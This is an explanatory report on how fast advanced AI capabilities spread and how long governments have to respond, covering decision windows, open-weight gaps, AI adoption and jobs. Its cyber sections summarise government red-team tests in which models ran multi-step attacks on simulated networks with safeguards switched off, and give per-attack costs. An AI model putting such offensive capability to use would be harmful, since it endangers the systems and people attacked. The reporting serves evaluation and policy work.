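# How fast advanced AI spreads and how long national leaders have to decide

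## What decision time means and why it may be short

Decision time is the time a government has to act on a new AI capability before its preferred response is no longer possible. It depends on how fast capabilities appear, spread to other developers and come into use, and on how fast public institutions notice, understand and respond to these changes. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

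In July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) said that policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions about AI, but that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. The panel, a group of 40 scientists that the General Assembly established in 2025, thought this "evidence dilemma" serious but not insurmountable. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned, in a statement that the United Nations (2026) released with the findings, that capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

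### Models and the ways they spread

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well at tasks such as writing text or computer code. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many developers keep their weights secret and run the model on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, tighten safeguards or close a customer's account. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The United Nations panel rates an open-weight developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none". It also sees an advantage for countries that depend on foreign technology, because they can keep sensitive data at home and the producer cannot revoke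 their access.

Writers on AI use the word "diffusion" for at least three processes. Release to customers happens on a particular day, when a company starts to offer a model. Replication is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and to open-weight models; the time it takes to get from a closed model to an open-weight one is the open-weight gap, which researchers have tended to measure in months. Adoption is the spread of a capability into actual use by people, firms and public bodies. It needs data, skills and reorganised work, and a firm can have access to a model for a long time without any of them. (The panel reserves "diffusion" for something later still, the uneven spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries once adoption has begun.)

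Release, replication and adoption each close off different choices. After release, a government can no longer test the model before the public can use it. Once others replicate the model's capability, restricting the original developer's customers is much less useful, because they can get it elsewhere. And once hospitals or ministries have rebuilt their work around a system, removing it is expensive. Slow adoption should give a security ministry little reassurance, because a criminal group needs only one working copy and can use it before the average firm has retrained its staff.

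### The decision window and the response time

The decision window, W, is the time from the first reliable sign of a capability to the point after which a given choice is no longer available. The response time, R, is the time a government needs to make that choice and carry it out:

$$R = t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{assessment}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{implementation}}$$

A government is late when R exceeds W.

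Decision time starts when the sign exists, which can be well before any official sees it. If a company's own tests reveal a capability in March and the company tells the government in April, detection has used up a month of the window. The United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assessment comes next, and the panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change. Even specialists struggle to keep up. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an early update because a yearly report was too slow.

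The end of R is less obvious. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on AI in robots, counts a response as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Even this test is lenient for the purposes of W, because a regulator can open a review on the last day of the window and still change nothing in time.

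*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar inequality, but it compares the response time with the interval between consequential changes to deployed systems. If the interval is shorter, officials are still dealing with one change when another arrives. The paper notes that this alone does not show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the new change, or the developer may postpone deployment until a response is ready. The same caution applies to R and W, because being late for a choice is harmful only to the extent that the choice was needed.

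In a hypothetical example, a company finds in tests on day 0 that its new model can break into hospital computer systems. The company will sell access from day 60, and an open-weight model with the same ability will appear on day 180. The health minister wants every hospital to repair its software before anyone can download such a model, so W is 180 days.

| Step (all figures invented) | Government without preparation | Government that decided in advance |
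|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 days | 5 days |
| Assessment | 40 days | 20 days |
| Decision | 50 days | 5 days |
| Implementation: repairing the software | 90 days | 90 days |
| Response time R | 210 days | 120 days |
| Result when W is 180 days | 30 days late | 60 days to spare |

The prepared government saved 90 days through steps it took before day 0. It had an agreement for pre-release access, which lets a government body test a model before the developer offers it to customers. It already employed the testers, and the cabinet had agreed that a positive test would trigger the repair order without further debate. These steps did not make the repairs themselves any faster. If the open-weight model had arrived on day 100, the prepared government would also have been late, unless it had started the repairs when it detected the capability on day 5, before its testers had finished. If the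 window had been shorter than 90 days, only repairs begun before the first sign of the capability would have been in time.

Now suppose the minister instead wants the company to hold back the model until the hospitals are safe. This is possible only until sales begin on day 60, so W is 60 days. Asking the company and getting its agreement takes 5 days instead of 90. The unprepared government needs 125 days in total, which is far too late, while the prepared one needs 35 and can act in time. A plan to train more hospital security staff might have a window of several years. All three choices concern the same model in the same week, but each has its own W, so nobody can answer "how long do we have on AI?" without specifying the choice to be made.

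*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes much the same separation in terms of policy. Security measures should respond to demonstrations of capability, which requires monitoring before deployment. Policies on jobs and education can respond to measurable effects on wages and employment. Research programmes and computing infrastructure take so long to build that work on them should continue whatever the forecasts. The paper acknowledges that its approach to jobs and education assumes disruption takes years to unfold, and that a government that waits for job losses before it builds any protection leaves workers exposed in the meantime.

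Older weapons show how long R has been when states had time to respond. Large-scale use of chemical weapons began in 1915, but a ban on their use followed only in 1925 and a comprehensive convention in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which sets out these dates, points out that in both cases governments could learn from the weapons' use before they wrote the treaties. The paper assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI able to change a country's economy, security or balance of power within a few years, would need rules before anyone deployed it. It also says that expert forecasts of AI progress do not estimate the window. The assumption is a reason to take short windows seriously for a few choices, but it does not establish how long any of them would be.

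### What deciding in advance can and cannot do

The formula adds the four steps as if each began when the last one ended. A government can overlap them, for instance by ordering repairs while its scientists are still arguing, if it accepts that it will sometimes act on a false alarm. Deciding in advance is a more orderly way to save time, but its value depends on the emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) judges which government powers and resources various AI crises would call for, and whether officials could use them in time without specific preparation. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system need as many as 12 of the 13 rated items, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap defeats the whole response. Biological scenarios depend on few of the items. These ratings are judgments, since there is almost no record of such crises to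 measure, but the reasoning is sound because an improvised response that needs many parts at once can fail at any of them.

A rule written in advance can fit the wrong technology. Some current rules use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs extra risk management. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computation while the model is answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a training threshold does not capture this. The same problem recurs in the arguments over the European Union's AI Act. A trigger based on what a model can do in a test should stay useful longer than one based on how its developer built it, but running the test adds time back to the assessment.

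### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is among the scholars most associated with the term. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he warned against writing statutes to last 20 years for technologies that nobody yet understands. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he had argued that the gap was widening because technology was accelerating while the law was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock, regulation "ossified" and court cases moving very slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. In 2001, for example, an American appeals court ruled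 on conduct by Microsoft that was already six years old, and the judges remarked that six years seemed an eternity in that industry.

Slow lawmaking has some benefits, since people can plan around stable rules and early regulation can lock in a poor version of a technology. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant recommends soft law for AI, which covers standards, codes of conduct and other commitments without direct legal force. Marchant concedes that soft law is far from perfect but argues that the alternatives are worse. In terms of R, soft law shortens the decision but leaves implementation uncertain, because a company can abandon its commitments.

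Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem, but it would do less to resolve a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, when society could still control it, people do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Firms have invested in the technology, users have come to depend on it, and both will defend it. Even a government that could legislate overnight would have to choose between acting before it understands the harms and acting later against entrenched interests. The United Nations panel's evidence dilemma is closely related.

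Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling show that later writers often cite it without them. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies in which mistakes are quick to find and inexpensive to correct, and being wary of projects with long lead times and high capital costs. All of these lengthen W by preserving choices. By that standard, publishing the weights of a powerful model and building a national health service around a single foreign supplier are both poor choices for anyone who may later want to reverse them. Genus and Stirling also find the theory incomplete, because Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to share in decisions about it but did not say how to identify them or give them real influence.

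*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, surveys four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often does catch up, so the record since 1980 is better than the starkest version of the dilemma implies. Industrial countries cleaned up cars, although they began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Civil aviation became extraordinarily safe. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of the dilemma, has done far less harm than people feared, partly because a small number of competent operators run the plants and engineers can build in several layers of protection. According to the article, catching up late works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

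How much of this applies to AI depends on which features we compare. A closed frontier model has few operators, as a reactor does, but a model that anyone can download has an unknown number. New technologies are also easier to manage when they cause harm in familiar ways, and an AI system that breaks into computers still exploits flaws that defenders know how to repair. But the article's list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes general-purpose AI well.

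### Middle powers

Most governments face all this with models that foreign companies built. By the United Nations panel's count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Here, "middle power" means a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence that does not develop the leading frontier models, which excludes the United States and China.

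Scholars disagree about what "middle power" means. In international relations, some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have often used it for the most advanced economies outside the two leading countries. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) consider that definition too narrow because it excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in their sample. They instead classify jurisdictions by whether they host a frontier developer, using the threshold in a Californian law of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but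 outside estimates suggest that neither has passed the threshold, so both countries count as middle powers.

According to Schwab and colleagues, these states must all govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. In the hospital example, such a government could still order the repairs. It could ask the company to wait but could do little to insist, and it might learn of the capability on day 60, at the same time as the customers.

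## From a restricted model to a free download

In the hospital example, an open-weight model matched the closed model 120 days after the closed model went on sale. That figure was made up, but researchers' estimates of real intervals mostly fall between three and ten months.

### How to compute an open-weight gap

The simplest way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract the release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the data for this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number.

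On 20 April 2026 Moonshot, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60 on the index. The first closed model in Epoch's data to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.45. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores slightly lower than Kimi, at 150.00. Kimi therefore came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of about five months.

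But Gemini 3 Pro is better than Kimi K2.6, so five months is probably too short. Counting from GPT-5 gives 256 days, more than eight months, which is too long. A straight line between the two closed models reaches Kimi's score in late September 2025, which makes the gap almost seven months. Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so there is seldom a closed model exactly level with the one catching up. The newsletter writer scaling01 prefers fitted lines for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

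Epoch's own averages follow a more lenient rule. For each day in a period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculates the index many times from resampled test results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The uncertainty is large (Kimi K2.6's score could plausibly lie anywhere from 148 to 159), so this rule can match an open model with a closed one that is newer and probably somewhat better. Because Epoch measures the gap daily, it also grows until someone publishes a better open model, then drops.

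By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open model's central estimate must be the higher of the two. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so four months is a low estimate for a gap of that size.

In October 2025 Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months, or about 7 points, for the period since January 2023. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the three-month figure is an average over almost three years and the four-month figure is an average over five months. Scores on the index also changed between the two datasets. OpenAI's o3 model scores 144 in the earlier data and 147 in the later data.

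### The gap in hacking ability

The gap in a dangerous skill can be longer or shorter than the average across many skills. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the gap separately for breaking into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026. The institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

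The two ends of the July range come from two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some of which a data analyst might manage and others of which need an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. The second uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack alone. On a range with 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

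The open models were cheaper as well. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2.

Epoch's estimate for October 2026 is at the upper end of AISI's range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had reached 171 by then, but caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

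A leading open model can also do much worse on cyber tests than its general reputation suggests. When British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it failed in all 41 attempts to produce the most serious kind of exploit, code that takes control of a target. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Moonshot's next model came much closer to the most capable models.

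### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company had cut hacking data before doing so. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026 that Anthropic restricts access to. The two performed about equally on three new ranges, making Kimi the first open-weight model to reach that level in AISI's tests.

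In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports that the testers gave both models the same tools and no internet connection. They switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot supplies it, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. The first range was a small company network with ordinary protections, which the models attacked from inside. In the second, they started outside a better-protected version of the same network. The third had no deliberately planted weaknesses.

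| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro: complete attacks | Claude Mythos 5: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, from inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Better-protected network, from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, though one attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Network without a known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the comparison can reveal only large differences. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks also had no defenders, human or automated, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI did not test exploit writing, which Kimi K3 had failed at in July.

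Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost about as much as successful ones, one complete attack would cost roughly $140 on the first range and $420 on the second, far less than a skilled person would charge for days of work.

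Closed developers still appear to have their lead. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already broken into the third network, and AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and private copies weren't available until November, about five months after Mythos 5. But the models that arrive after this delay are now more capable. Moonshot's cut to the hacking data may have weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it still matched the best closed models of June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027 with the best closed models of December 2026.

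### The gap between the United States and China

American companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023. Epoch finds that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

China's average lag can be longer than the four-month open-weight gap, even though Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, because the two averages cover different periods. American companies were more important in open-weight AI during the earlier period. In July 2024, for example, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B ten weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the two have almost the same score in Epoch AI's data. On a given day and by a single method, China cannot be further behind than its own open models, since its best model must be at least as good as its best open one.

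Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, which may be similar in size to a gap of seven months. Epoch's open-weight gap of 8 points is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, yet developers of open models needed at least four months to cover it. A percentage is of little use for estimating decision time until it is converted into months.

### Why the estimates differ

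| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests | Open and closed models, hacking, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
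| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Faisal, on AISI's December 2026 test | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | About 4½ months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |

Some of the variation comes from the matching rules, as Kimi K2.6 showed, and some comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train a model to do well on a public benchmark. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so Epoch AI suspects that their developers train for the public ones more aggressively than closed developers do. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap closer to seven or eight months. Private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers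 often keep their questions secret by running Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

All of the estimates leave out models that nobody outside a company can test. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or commercial reasons. A capability may therefore have existed for months before the date from which Epoch counts. Those months give a government extra time to prepare only if it has pre-release access, because otherwise it does not know that the capability exists.

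Progress at the frontier also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber tests. In July AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat that spring's jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the ranges suggest that open models have since done so, at least for long attacks on simulated networks. But in Epoch's October data, the best open model was still 5 points below Mythos Preview. Epoch's index mostly reflects exploit building, which is a different skill, so both results could be right.

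Developers can catch up faster by training on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. This may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly on hacking. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so Claude's collected answers would contain few examples of that skill. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they saw abilities that an ordinary customer could hardly reach. If this explanation is right, a company can keep its lead in a dangerous skill for longer by blocking requests that would reveal it, even while rivals copy everything else. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still caught up with Mythos 5 on the ranges. Rivals also can't distill a model until it is released, or until they have at least some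 access to it, which gives the first developer a head start that does not depend on better research.

### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why capabilities can spread quickly while the same companies stay ahead. The cost of training a model to a given performance falls over time, because chips get cheaper and developers learn to use them better. More developers can then afford that performance (the "access effect"). But every developer, including the richest, can also train a better model than before on the same budget (the "performance effect").

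Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain model costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls tenfold each year. In two years a developer with $10 million can train it. By then, a developer with $1 billion can train something that would have cost $100 billion today. If the larger budget is $r$ times the smaller one, and costs fall by a factor of $k$ each year, the smaller developer follows after

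$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln k}$$

Here that is ln 100 / ln 10, or two years. Faster progress in efficiency shortens the lag but cannot remove it while one budget is larger than the other. (The formula assumes that both budgets stay the same and that nobody copies anybody.)

Real followers have been much quicker. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, against 150 for GPT-5 less than six months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about an eleventh of the computing power. Efficiency gains alone would explain this only if the computing power needed to reach a given score fell more than a hundredfold a year. Distillation may account for part of the difference, and Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative. The leaders still have a large advantage in resources. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to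 the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Using a model of a given quality also gets cheaper. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. In AISI's July tests, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was much smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices.

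Whether the leaders' advantage protects anyone depends on the task. A bank whose security staff can use the best closed model may find its weaknesses before an attacker with an open one does. The advantage matters less where an older capability is enough to cause harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Giving defenders a better model does not protect a computer on which nobody has installed the fix. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that because the largest developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, they should test for it and share what they find, and governments should use the time before it spreads to prepare.

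### Which choices the gap limits

Some choices are worth making only while the capability stays in closed models. For hacking, a government that wants a company to screen its customers or deny a dangerous capability to certain countries can expect the restriction to matter for perhaps four to seven months. Closed models will have advanced by then, so the restriction may still keep excluded customers from newer capabilities, but the government would have to renew it for each generation of models.

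Repairs to vulnerable systems have the same deadline, and a few months make a large difference. The hospital example used an invented gap of 120 days between sale and download, which is the short end of AISI's range. With a gap of seven months, W would be about 273 days, and the unprepared government, which needed 210, would finish about two months early. A minister cannot know in advance how long the gap will be, and the averages are a poor guide to the next model, so it is safer to plan for the short end. Even a long window may not be enough to repair every system. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought that the effort to repair the internet's software had sped up by October 2026, but expected the rise in newly discovered weaknesses to take a long time to level off.

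The deadline for pre-release testing is still the company's launch date, regardless of the open-weight gap. The gap also doesn't measure how long a government has to stop an open-weight release. Only the developer can postpone publication, and a government without authority over Moonshot or Z.ai has to persuade the company or the Chinese state.

Decisions about schools, employment or new data centres depend much more on how quickly people adopt AI and how long construction takes than on the gap between the best models and open-weight ones. The gap affects such plans mainly because a country that wants independence from suppliers has to use a weaker model. A middle power that runs its tax office on an open-weight model accepts a system some months behind the best, which is a small disadvantage if the work is routine and the alternative is a supplier that could cut off its access.

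## How quickly people, firms and governments take AI up

A rival developer can copy a capability within months, but an employer may need years to reorganise work around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use this difference to make the best-known case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with many chances along the way for people to steer it. If they are right, leaders have much more time than the pace of model releases suggests.

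### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan used the current four-stage version in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers that also appeared in the pair's newsletter.

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in software engineering |
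|---|---|---|
| Invention | Scientists work out the principles of electromagnetism | Language models become able to write code |
| Products | Companies build electrical appliances | Companies build coding agents, which write programs on a user's instructions |
| Early adoption | Owners put an electric generator where the steam engine stood, and gain little | Programmers try letting the agent do everything, then learn to supervise it |
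| Reorganisation | Owners rebuild their factories around the production line, a change that took about 40 years | Hardly begun; firms might one day write their own software instead of buying it |

Much of the argument relies on the example of factory electrification. A steam engine drove a whole factory through belts and gears, so simply replacing it with an electric motor changed little. The gains came when owners used electric motors to arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, different ways of hiring and training, and more freedom for workers on the floor, and owners could learn how to do it only by trying.

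Turning an invention into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero taught itself to play games such as chess in a matter of hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a company cannot safely put its cars on harder roads until they have coped with easier ones. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

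The normal-technology view does not require AI models to improve slowly. Some readers adopted it in 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers, in a guide in AI as Normal Technology that September, that they had probably misunderstood the view. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model is not evidence against the view, which has to be judged by what people do with the models.

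Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Their *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. Yet in November 2025 the two sides signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreeing that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. Firms adopt today's AI slowly partly because it is unreliable and needs fresh preparation for each new task, and strong AGI would by definition have neither problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.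 They doubt this will happen, because they think such a system would need long experience in the real world, not just in a laboratory.

In the joint statement, both sides expected that AI before strong AGI would be unable to operate on its own for long periods. That expectation has held up poorly, because the models in AISI's tests carried out attacks of more than 20 steps without human help. The *AI 2027* side added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, which now looks like the safer assumption.

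### Access, frequent use and reorganised work

A company can give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch, which enthusiasts cite as proof that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that the first two months mostly show how many people like to try a new app, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. It has grown many times over since then, so the slowdown was temporary. But the number of users is still weak evidence of how often people use AI, or for what.

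According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), 62% of people in the United States were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users used it every week, but only about a quarter, or roughly 15% of the population, used it every day. Two surveys show use at work rising towards 50%, but another shows it falling.

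Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The comparison favors AI because a computer was a large purchase and a chatbot is often free. Hours of use are a better measure of uptake. According to a study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share is probably higher now.

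Habits can also change faster than the normal-technology argument implies. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite this as evidence of slow adoption. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began to select the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

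Instant access also gives people less time to decide whether to use AI, an effect that Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed as an illusion and later accepted as real. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s often had to wait until they could afford a computer, and by then they had tried it at work or at a friend's house. Because AI involves no such wait, and doing nothing is also a choice, a school or ministry has to decide whether to use a new capability as soon as it hears of it.

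AI use is more common among large firms than small ones. In a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, analyzed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The figure was 32% when firms were weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. But 57% of all firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer.

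The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries. Firms in the United States had the highest adoption, and those in Mexico and South Africa the lowest. The executives expect these gaps to narrow over the next few years. They also expect to use more robotics and data analysis, but in most of the countries they expect to use less generative AI, which suggests that their firms do not yet depend on it.

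It is harder to measure how far people have reorganised their work around AI. The best evidence comes from software engineering, where adoption is furthest along. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only a 30% increase in software releases. People still had to decide what to build, test the result and take responsibility for it.

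Unreliability also holds back reorganisation. If an agent that scores 70% on a test succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can hand those tasks over. If it instead fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. He reported in AI as Normal Technology that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

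### Effects on jobs

If work changes slowly, jobs should disappear slowly too, and overall employment figures so far support this. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted a reply from Narayanan and Kapoor, disagrees with them about AI's dangers but accepts this point. American unemployment was below 5%, and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. New York State asks companies filing mass-layoff notices to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, and its layoffs accounted for 46 of the about 25,000 workers affected.

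Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, AI reduces employment mostly through slower hiring. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Slower hiring most hurts people who do not yet have a job, many of them young, and they do not appear in layoff figures. Stanford HAI sees signs that the harm is falling disproportionately on the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This evidence is tentative and compatible with healthy employment overall.

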